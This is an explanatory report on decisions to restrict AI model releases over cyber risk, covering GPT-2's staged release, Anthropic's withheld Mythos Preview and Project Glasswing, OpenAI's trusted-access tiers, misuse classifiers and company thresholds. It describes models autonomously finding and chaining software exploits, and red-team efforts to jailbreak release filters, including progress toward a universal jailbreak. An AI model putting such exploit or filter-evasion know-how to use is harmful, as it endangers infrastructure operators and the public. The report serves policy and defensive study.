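# Infrastructure risk and general misuse risk in decisions to restrict an AI model's release

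## Two kinds of harm and the ways to limit access to a model

AI developers, and more recently governments, sometimes limit who can use a new model because they fear some users would do harm with it. One fear is that the model will help someone damage essential systems such as power, water, hospitals and banking. Another is that it will help people commit many smaller crimes: fraud, phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) and ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). A restriction that makes sense against the first danger may do little about the second, and people often disagree about releases because they have different dangers in mind.

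In February 2019, the AI lab OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it worried about spam and disinformation. In April 2026, its rival Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit flaws in software that banks and power grids depend on. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public in the years between.

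### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word, using text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. It could write a page of coherent prose. On familiar topics it produced something reasonable about half the time, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. These are all high-volume nuisances or frauds, and the list did not include attacks on infrastructure such as power stations.

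So OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which has been associated with the decision ever since. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to talk.

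In May the company turned this into a plan it named staged release, in which it would publish a family of models from smallest to largest and pause after each to look for harm. It had released the small model in February, and it released a medium one of about 350 million parameters in May, a 774-million-parameter model in August and the full model in November. It gave outside partners the larger versions early to study. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls this the canonical case of using time as a policy instrument.

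The pauses produced evidence, not all of it reassuring. By August, OpenAI reported, researchers at Cornell had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Automatic detectors were about 90 to 95% accurate, but a working system would probably need at least 99.9%. Partners at the Middlebury Institute, a graduate school in California, later showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.

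OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model. Readers had rated its text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version that was already public, so releasing it seemed to add little. The company had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse", only some discussion of how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

The feared harms did not occur, but the nine-month delay did little to prevent them. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model five times the size. A likelier explanation is that the text was too unreliable to be useful to spammers. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more coherent. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted that the staged release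 had been much use, because the work was so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a precedent. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, objected to how OpenAI had handled the release and warned against hinting at dangers without supporting evidence. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the principle that researchers should consider misuse before they publish, whatever one thought of this particular model.

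Jack Clark ran OpenAI's policy work in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes him as saying that people who forecast AI harms may well be right about what will happen, but have "a poor record" of predicting when it will happen, at what scale and how severely. By 2024, anybody could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20.

The industry settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it, rather than withholding it. That remained the norm until Mythos Preview.

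### Critical infrastructure and general misuse

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy. In *SoK*, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), researchers at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, include energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance, and add national security and essential services to what a disruption would threaten. The definition should also cover the software these systems run on, since a flaw in a common operating system affects every hospital and bank that uses it.

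General misuse harms many victims through many separate incidents, each small compared with an infrastructure failure. The usual examples are phishing, fraud and commodity ransomware (the kind criminals can buy ready-made).

The clearest difference is the severity of each event. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark from SB-53, California's law on advanced AI, which treats a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The paper also cites FBI figures for internet crime reported in 2024, which show 859,532 complaints and $16.6 billion in losses. At an average of about $19,000 a complaint, it would take more than 50,000 complaints to equal one billion-dollar failure.

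General misuse is more frequent than attacks on infrastructure. The FBI's figures amount to more than 2,300 complaints a day, and the year's losses come to over sixteen times the Californian benchmark. The true total is higher, because many victims never report. Anterola and colleagues use a worldwide estimate of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which also counts spending on defence. Small harms therefore add up to a large total. They can also be counted, whereas crippling attacks on infrastructure are so rare that a forecaster has few past cases to go on and has to reason from what attackers could do.

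Imminence is how soon harm could follow a release, given attackers' access and intent and the time defenders need to prepare. If criminals could turn a model on a widely used program within a week, and the firms that run the program need three months to fix it, the danger is imminent. It would not be if the criminals needed a year to do this with the same model and the firms needed three days. Fraud takes almost no preparation, since a swindler can use a better writing tool on the day it appears, and the public has no fix to install. Attackers who target infrastructure usually have to do more first, such as getting into the network and learning how the equipment works, and defenders can use that time to prepare.

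The two kinds of harm also differ in how reversible they are. A death caused by a hospital system outage is permanent, whereas a bank can refund a stolen payment and a company can restore its files from a backup, though many victims never get their money back.

That last example also shows that the two categories are hard to separate in practice. A gang that sends the same ransomware to a thousand organisations may hit a hospital without aiming at infrastructure. In arguing for caution about Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that even smaller attacks, on a single hospital or school, can put lives at risk. The gang's tool and motive are those of ordinary crime, and the attack is an infrastructure failure only because of who the victim is. A developer therefore cannot deal with infrastructure risk just by watching for spies and saboteurs.

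### Zero-days, patching and operational technology

Most of the recent argument is about zero-day vulnerabilities. A zero-day vulnerability is a mistake in software that the people who could fix it do not yet know about, so no fix exists. The name refers to the zero days they have had to work on it. Whoever finds the mistake first can report it or write an exploit, which is code that uses the mistake to break in.

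To patch a software flaw, somebody has to report it, the software's maintainers have to confirm it and write a correction, and then every organisation that runs the software has to install the new version. Until then, attackers can exploit the flaw. Publishing the patch can even help them, because a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the correction and attack organisations that have not installed it yet. A model that finds flaws quickly speeds up discovery for both attackers and defenders, but it does not speed up the later steps.

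Patching is slowest in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves, where failure would do the most harm. An intruder in an office network can steal or lock data, but one who reaches operational technology may be able to stop a pump. The equipment often has to run without a break, so a water company may have to wait for planned maintenance to install a patch, whereas an office can restart its laptops overnight. Thapa and colleagues also point to old systems and short windows for testing among the constraints on operators.

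### Release conditions

A developer can publish a model, withhold it or give partial access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, cloud-based, downloadable and fully open. The list for cyber misuse is slightly different, because who has access and what the developer blocks matter more.

| Release condition | Who can use the model, and how | What the developer can do afterwards |
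|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them | Nothing about copies already downloaded |
| Public access | Anyone can send requests to the developer's servers | Monitor use, limit it, ban users, withdraw the model |
| Filtered access | Anyone can send requests, but automatic checks block dangerous ones | All of the above, and tighten or loosen the filters |
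| Trusted access | Only users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Remove a user, change the terms, widen the group |
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Open it up later under any other condition |

A developer can limit access to the same model in two ways. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with safeguards against hacking, to everyone, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

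For reversibility, the most important distinction is between the first row and the rest. A developer can move from internal use towards openness at any time, but it cannot undo a release of open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how, after a download, another party can remove the safety mechanisms, retrain the model, build it into an autonomous tool and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Seen this way, GPT-2's staged release made each step smaller but still irreversible, since OpenAI published weights each time.

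The largest open models, however, require so much computing power that *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places the danger mainly with well-resourced attackers, not with anyone who has a laptop. Restrictions on access can also fail. In 2022 Stability AI meant to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but Solaiman recounts that they leaked after 12 days. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) sets out the risks that internal use carries, from theft of the weights and from employees. Switching off a hosted model also doesn't undo what users have already done with it, and exploits they wrote with it can still work.

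### What a model adds

A criminal who uses a model to commit a fraud might have committed it anyway. Counterfactual uplift is how much more success, speed or scale an attacker achieves with the model than they could have without it. Anterola and colleagues express it as yearly harm with AI minus yearly harm without it, where yearly harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage of a success.

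A hypothetical gang makes 1,000 attempts a year, succeeds in 2% of them and does $50,000 of damage with each success. Its 20 successes cause $1 million of harm. With a new model, it makes 1,500 attempts and succeeds in 3%, so its 45 successes cause $2.25 million of harm. The uplift is the $1.25 million increase. Attributing the full $2.25 million to the model would nearly double the true figure, because $1 million of harm would have happened anyway.

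The answer depends heavily on what "without it" means. If a free older model already gets the gang to 42 successes, the new release adds only three, or $150,000, and that smaller amount is its marginal risk. OpenAI reasoned the same way in 2019 when it compared scores of 6.91 and 6.72.

### The decision

A developer with a capable new model, or a government with power over one, has to set release conditions before it knows how attackers will use the model. Loose conditions bring a fairly predictable increase in fraud and ransomware, along with a hard-to-estimate chance of an irreversible failure. Tight conditions harm small software maintainers, who could have used the model to find flaws before attackers did, and people with ordinary uses for it. They may also fail to stop attackers because, as Commey argues, withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get a similar capability.

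People disagree about whether and how to limit access to a model, and they hold five main views. Some would hold a model back for as long as it could break infrastructure that defenders have not had time to repair. Supporters of general release answer that filters and identity checks can stop the dangerous uses while everyone else benefits. A third group would give harm to infrastructure no special status and would add up all the expected harm under each release condition. A fourth group opposes restriction because they think it weakens defenders and concentrates power, while determined attackers find another way. A fifth group thinks a company should not make this decision alone and would give governments the power to block a release.

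## The case for withholding a model while infrastructure is exposed

The argument for withholding a model is mostly about timing. Its supporters accept that attackers will eventually get the model or one like it. They want the people who maintain the software behind banks, power grids and hospitals to get it first and have time to fix that software.

### The argument and its assumptions

The argument starts from the model's ability to find flaws in software that almost everything else runs on, such as operating systems and web browsers, and to write working exploits for them. The most forceful version comes from the blogger thezvi, who writes in *Claude Mythos* that if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to anyone with a credit card, attackers would have gained "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits for essentially all the software on Earth". This assumes that a flaw in shared software leads fairly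 directly to damage in the systems built on it. Sometimes it does, but an intruder usually has to do more work to reach physical equipment.

Supporters of withholding a model claim that repairing a system takes longer than attacking it, and assume that models speed up attackers' work more than defenders'. This is plausible for now, since a better model does little to get organisations to install patches sooner. It would become less plausible if models also got good at writing and testing patches.

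Supporters of withholding a model also expect similar models to spread. Their argument works only if this happens neither too soon nor too late, and it is strongest when the developer's lead lasts some months. If a rival publishes an equally good model the following week, defenders gain only a week. If nobody can match the model for ten years, there is no hurry, and the developer could give it to defenders one at a time.

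Defenders should therefore have the model first, assuming that the developer chooses the right defenders, that they repair the flaws they find, and that nobody else gains access (unauthorised users did gain access to Mythos Preview). Giving defenders access matters as much as keeping others out, because if the developer locked the model away from everyone, the flaws would go unfound and defenders would be no better prepared when a rival's model appeared.

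Suppose attackers need 7 days to find and exploit a flaw in a program with a new model, and the firms that run the program need 90 days to find and repair its flaws with the same model. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the firms are exposed for 83 days. If the firms get it 60 days early, the exposure falls to 23 days. But if a rival releases an equally good model 30 days into the head start, attackers begin then, and the firms are exposed for 53 days. The useful head start therefore ends when the developer releases the model or when attackers get an equivalent, whichever comes first.

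### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and would instead give it to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, according to its *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with the model.

Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, nearly all without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five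 million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs on most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

The maintainers had patched all of these flaws by the time Anthropic described them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaw now.

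Exploiting flaws is harder than finding them, and Mythos Preview was much better at it than earlier models. Anthropic reports that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a test built on those flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded reliably and used four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that contains an intruder, so these exploits would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer. In other work, though, the model chained four vulnerabilities into an exploit that did get past such barriers, according to technical notes that Willison quotes.

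Anthropic cited both infrastructure risk and general misuse risk as reasons for its decision. It said the software in question runs banking systems, stores medical records, links logistics networks and keeps power grids working, and that state-backed attackers from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia have already threatened systems like these. It also said that models had sharply cut the cost and skill that hacking requires, so attacks of every sort could become more frequent and more destructive. Anthropic added that the United States and its allies must keep their lead in AI, but this is a reason to build such models and has little to do with withholding this one.

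Concern about infrastructure explains the programme's design better than concern about general misuse does. The company started with the maintainers of Linux, and it probably would have started elsewhere if its main worry were fraud. Repairing operating systems and browsers also hinders ransomware gangs, but it does almost nothing to stop well-written phishing messages.

Anthropic withheld the model based on a judgement about that particular model, not because a rule required it. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that the decision does not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under that policy, it had assessed chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) and the automation of research, and had concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. The decision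 therefore did not come from a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which a developer commits to adding safeguards or withholding a model. This allowed Anthropic to act on a danger that the policy would have let through, but outsiders cannot predict when it would do the same again.

### Members, money and conditions

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch: the technology companies Microsoft, Apple, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software; and JPMorganChase, the only bank. None was a power or water company. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, to scan their own code and open-source code. Starting with suppliers makes sense because one fix from Microsoft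 can protect far more machines than a fix at a single utility, though the utility still has to install Microsoft's fix.

Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 per million that it wrote. The terms limited participants to cybersecurity work. Automatic monitors watched for misuse but blocked nothing, because defenders sometimes need to write exploits to test their own systems.

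Anthropic wanted the public to have models of this class eventually, once it had better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less risky Claude Opus model. It did not specify how much infrastructure defenders had to repair before release. This departs from the argument for withholding, though that was probably unavoidable. Anthropic estimated that defending the world's software might take years, while AI would advance substantially within months, so waiting for the repairs would have meant holding the model back long after others had caught up. Glasswing gave defenders a head start, and filters were supposed to take over from it. Anthropic followed this plan when it released Fable 5 to everyone in June with safeguards against hacking, whether or not the repairs had gone far enough.

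### Supervisors and operators

The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve met with banks about the danger, and Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, approved of Anthropic's restraint. Banks run much of the same software and owe one another money, so a flaw that stops several at once could spread trouble to the rest. These responses show that financial authorities found the threat believable, but they are weaker evidence that withholding the model would work, since few people outside Glasswing could test it.

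Later warnings supported the claim that time was short. On June 22 the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said in a joint statement, "The timeline is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They told company boards that having security controls was not enough, and that leaders had to be confident the controls would work in a real incident.

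On August 27 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, wrote in an open letter that defenders had "a limited window". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the signatories also thought AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. Some of these companies sell the models, the defences or both, so their warning deserves a little more caution than the agencies'.

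By then Anthropic had widened the programme. On June 2, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that about 150 organisations would join the roughly 50 original partners, who had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The new members included power, water and health organisations, and each had to meet security requirements. Adding them made up for a weakness in the original list, because a water company knows which old program controls a pump and when it can safely switch the pump off, and a software supplier usually doesn't. Still, 200 organisations are a small share of those that run essential services. A small utility without security staff would gain little from a model that finds flaws, because somebody has to read the findings and act on them.

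Glasswing started as an urgent project. In October Anthropic moved its members into the Cyber Verification Program, a standing system that gives security professionals trusted access at three tiers.

### Marketing and scarce computing power

A sceptic could attribute the April decision to commercial motives instead of concern about infrastructure. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell is good publicity for the company that made it, and a company short of computing power might prefer to serve 50 customers instead of millions.

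Anthropic certainly stood to gain from restricting the model. In the same announcement, it said that Mythos Preview had the highest scores of any model on a variety of coding tasks, and its partners included some of the world's largest buyers of software. By September, both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), they had to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. Visibly restricting a powerful model helps with both investors and governments.

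The computing explanation is harder to judge. At the prices Anthropic set, $100 million in credits would pay for 800 billion tokens of the model's output, which is a lot to give away if capacity is scarce. But credits cost a company less than their face value, and a public launch might have needed far more capacity. OpenAI did something similar in September, when it said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers at first. That doesn't settle the matter, because OpenAI may have been responding to the same danger or to how well the announcement had worked for Anthropic.

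Anthropic's commercial interest in withholding Mythos Preview does not by itself make the decision wrong. The flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux were real, and the projects' maintainers patched them. But that interest is a good reason to have someone other than the seller measure how dangerous a model is, particularly as some researchers doubt that Mythos Preview was as far ahead as Anthropic suggested.

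### Cryptography and the weight of severity

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to something that posed a much less immediate danger. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, protects bank logins and can secure a city's electrical grid (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). A break in a widely used method would expose many kinds of infrastructure at once. Everyone who relied on the method would have to switch to different mathematics, because correcting one program would not be enough.

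Anthropic had already published cryptographic findings in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack, found with Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. It also described a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was already choosing replacements for its older cryptographic methods and AI could test the candidates.

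The later findings concern cryptography that people rely on today. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the US government. They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers that could one day break much of today's encryption.

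Ordinary users lose very little when companies withhold a mathematical discovery, as they did here, but when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, programmers went without an excellent coding tool. However, the companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and these may hinder honest researchers.

The government may have wanted to limit the research as well as keep it secret. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking agency, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause cryptography research, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Any further work was to go to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

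Accounts differ on what happened next. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) wrote that the laboratories had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused. In *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, Faisal (2026) reported that, according to Reuters' sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused, and Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. In *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, Barrett (2026) reported that the NSA disputed the reports on December 8 and said it was not slowing AI. In their joint statement, the companies did not mention a pause and agreed that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

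If no infrastructure is about to fail, the severity of the possible harm seems to be the only reason left to withhold a model. Severity cannot be enough by itself, because someone can always describe a disaster to which a capable model might contribute, and a developer that used this standard would never release a model.

But the cryptography case involves imminence as well as severity, and imminence depends on both how soon attackers could strike and how long defenders need. An executive order in June gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. If attackers needed four years to rediscover and exploit the weaknesses, the threat would not be immediate, but an agency that finished in 2035 would still be exposed for at least four years. Some of the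 harm has already begun. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt when they can.

Delay is useful here because organisations can install a replacement that already exists. Without one, secrecy would only postpone the loss. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to the replacement from several years away to the first half of 2027. Severity helps determine how long a delay is justified, but the case for withholding also requires a plausible attack and a repair that defenders can work on during the delay.

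Secrecy also has drawbacks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that officials have not named the affected methods, which leaves the public and security specialists to work from hints. A hospital, for example, cannot sensibly decide which systems to replace first if it cannot find out which are weak. Soghoian expects a rushed replacement to cost more than a planned one and to cause outages in important systems. He also thinks telling laboratories to stop this research would be unwise and futile.

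The laboratories could name the affected methods and still keep the attacks secret. That would tell attackers where to look, but it might add little to what they have already guessed. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which received a briefing, has publicly advised people to assume that the attacks affect RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two methods that web encryption mainly relies on.

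## The case for general release with filters and identity checks

When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, it kept the model from attackers, but also from accountants, biologists and web designers who had no intention of attacking computer systems. Supporters of general release would restrict the dangerous capability instead of the whole model. They would give everyone the model, use automatic filters to block requests that could help an attacker, and offer a version with fewer blocks to people who can show that they defend computer systems.

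One argument for general release is that most users would hardly notice the filters. In early data on Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, the filters activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. Withholding the model would have prevented all the other sessions too. Another argument is that general release reaches more defenders. A company that picks its partners will think of Microsoft and Cisco first, and it will miss most of the people who maintain important software, many of whom work in small firms or on volunteer projects.

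This only works for a model the developer hosts, and it assumes that a filter or identity check can tell an attacker from a defender who asks for the same thing.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and expanded it on April 14, a week after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) set out a plan to reach thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams responsible for critical software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's more restrictive rollout.

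The programme works in tiers. Anyone can use OpenAI's general models with the usual safeguards. People who verify their identity get the same models with fewer interruptions when a request, such as one for vulnerability research, could serve either attack or defence. The check uses a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processes, according to Willison (2026). Customers willing to prove they work as defenders can ask for higher tiers, and those in the highest can use the GPT-5.4-Cyber model.

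OpenAI trained GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its GPT-5.4 model, to refuse fewer security requests. The model can also analyse compiled software, the form in which most companies sell their programs, without the source code. This is useful to a power company that bought its control software without the source code, and equally useful to a criminal who doesn't have the code either. OpenAI therefore first gave the model to vetted security firms, organisations and researchers. It also warned that it might limit access for customers whose use it cannot see, such as those whose agreements prevent OpenAI from keeping records of their requests.

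OpenAI defended reaching so many people by arguing that the danger depends on the user, and on how well the developer can see what the user is doing, as much as on the model. It wanted to rely on objective criteria and increasingly automatic checks, and did not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It also saw no sense in waiting for models to cross some future threshold, because people were already getting stronger results from existing models by giving them better tools and more computing time.

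As Willison pointed out, anyone who wanted OpenAI's best security tools still had to apply through a separate Google form, so OpenAI was choosing those users much as Anthropic was. An ID check also doesn't show what someone intends. Its main value may be that it gives OpenAI a named person to ban or report.

In September OpenAI took the same approach with a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. It planned to extend the model's most advanced cyber abilities beyond the first testers later, through another programme, Daybreak Blue. Fortune (2026) reported that these testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. So outsiders cannot tell whether any water company got early access.

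### One model, released twice

Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement on June 9, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice.

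The cyber filter has two stages, as SC Media described at the launch. A probe first scans the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, which makes the final decision.

Sending flagged requests to a weaker model makes false alarms less disruptive. A web designer whom the filter mistakes for a hacker still gets an answer from Anthropic's next-best model. Anthropic could therefore set the filters strictly, and it admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The fallback helps security researchers less, because the flagged work is usually what they wanted the stronger model for.

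Members of Project Glasswing could switch to Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards. Anthropic described it as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, so the company had not decided since April that such models were less dangerous. But in those nine weeks it had come to consider its filters "robust enough for a general release". It also had a commercial reason to release, having confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier (Fortune, 2026).

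The evidence for the filters was encouraging, though Anthropic had not had long to collect it. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting weaknesses, without finding a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards on many tasks). Another outside partner sent harmful requests in single messages, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing, and criminals would have much more time to look for one.

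Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive that it would notice an attacker before the damage spread. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on its strongest models, including business customers' traffic, for 30 days. Some hospitals and law firms may find this hard to accept.

A US export-control directive took both models offline in June, and Anthropic added safeguards before it brought Fable 5 back. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, again share one set of weights, and flagged requests still mostly go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that, as a result, Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. The underlying model is far stronger without the filter. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts in a test on Firefox flaws without the browser's sandbox.

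Anthropic relaxed one rule in Fable 5.1, which lets anyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks the same search in compiled programs. The reasoning is that defenders usually have the source code for what they protect and attackers often don't. That makes sense for software a bank writes itself, but less for Linux, whose source code anyone can read. The rule also puts a power company at a disadvantage if it bought its control software and has only the compiled version.

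Customers can also benefit from Mythos 5.1 without direct access to it. Anthropic's Claude Security product, available to any customer on the Enterprise plan, uses the model to scan a customer's code and suggest patches for a person to review. This could suit a small organisation that would never qualify as a security firm, if it has someone who can judge the patches.

### The written tests for restricting a model

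A company that releases models this way needs a rule for when ordinary safeguards are not enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for cyber ability. A model reaches High if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

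OpenAI commits not to release a model it rates High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model rated Critical, it also requires safeguards during development. Neither rating prohibits release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes stronger protections against misuse and closer monitoring. OpenAI's most severe rating therefore led to tighter safeguards and a delay of some weeks before public release.

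In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, the test is whether a model helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The additional harm is measured against a world without generative AI, so a model is not cleared just because a rival has already released a similar one. An April 2026 update added a set of lower levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, these levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches the main threshold.

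Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had no cyber threshold in early 2026, and the version that took effect on July 8 still has none. An earlier version had mentioned destructive cyberattacks but left the threshold undecided, and the February rewrite dropped the category. On April 2, five days before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

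Anthropic's separate framework for complying with Californian and European law does have two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known methods of attack but still needs people to complete large operations. A Tier 2 model runs entire operations by itself and develops new methods. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but says the model is getting closer to Tier 2.

With rules this different, a model can cross one company's threshold and not another's. OpenAI rated the models before Astra, including GPT-5.5, as High rather than Critical. Under Google DeepMind's test, someone would have to consider GPT-5.5's ability to automate attacks and also estimate how much extra damage attackers would do with it. If the estimate fell short of "severe", the model would not reach Google DeepMind's threshold, even though it reached OpenAI's High threshold.

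Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross, but OpenAI might well have rated the model Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cites, as part of the evidence for Astra's rating, an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and a combination of flaws that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system. Anthropic had reported the same kinds of exploit from Mythos Preview in April. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview could do this across "many" critical systems with no human help, as OpenAI's definition requires. Yet Anthropic places Mythos 5.1, which it says is at least as strong as Mythos Preview, in the lower of its two tiers.

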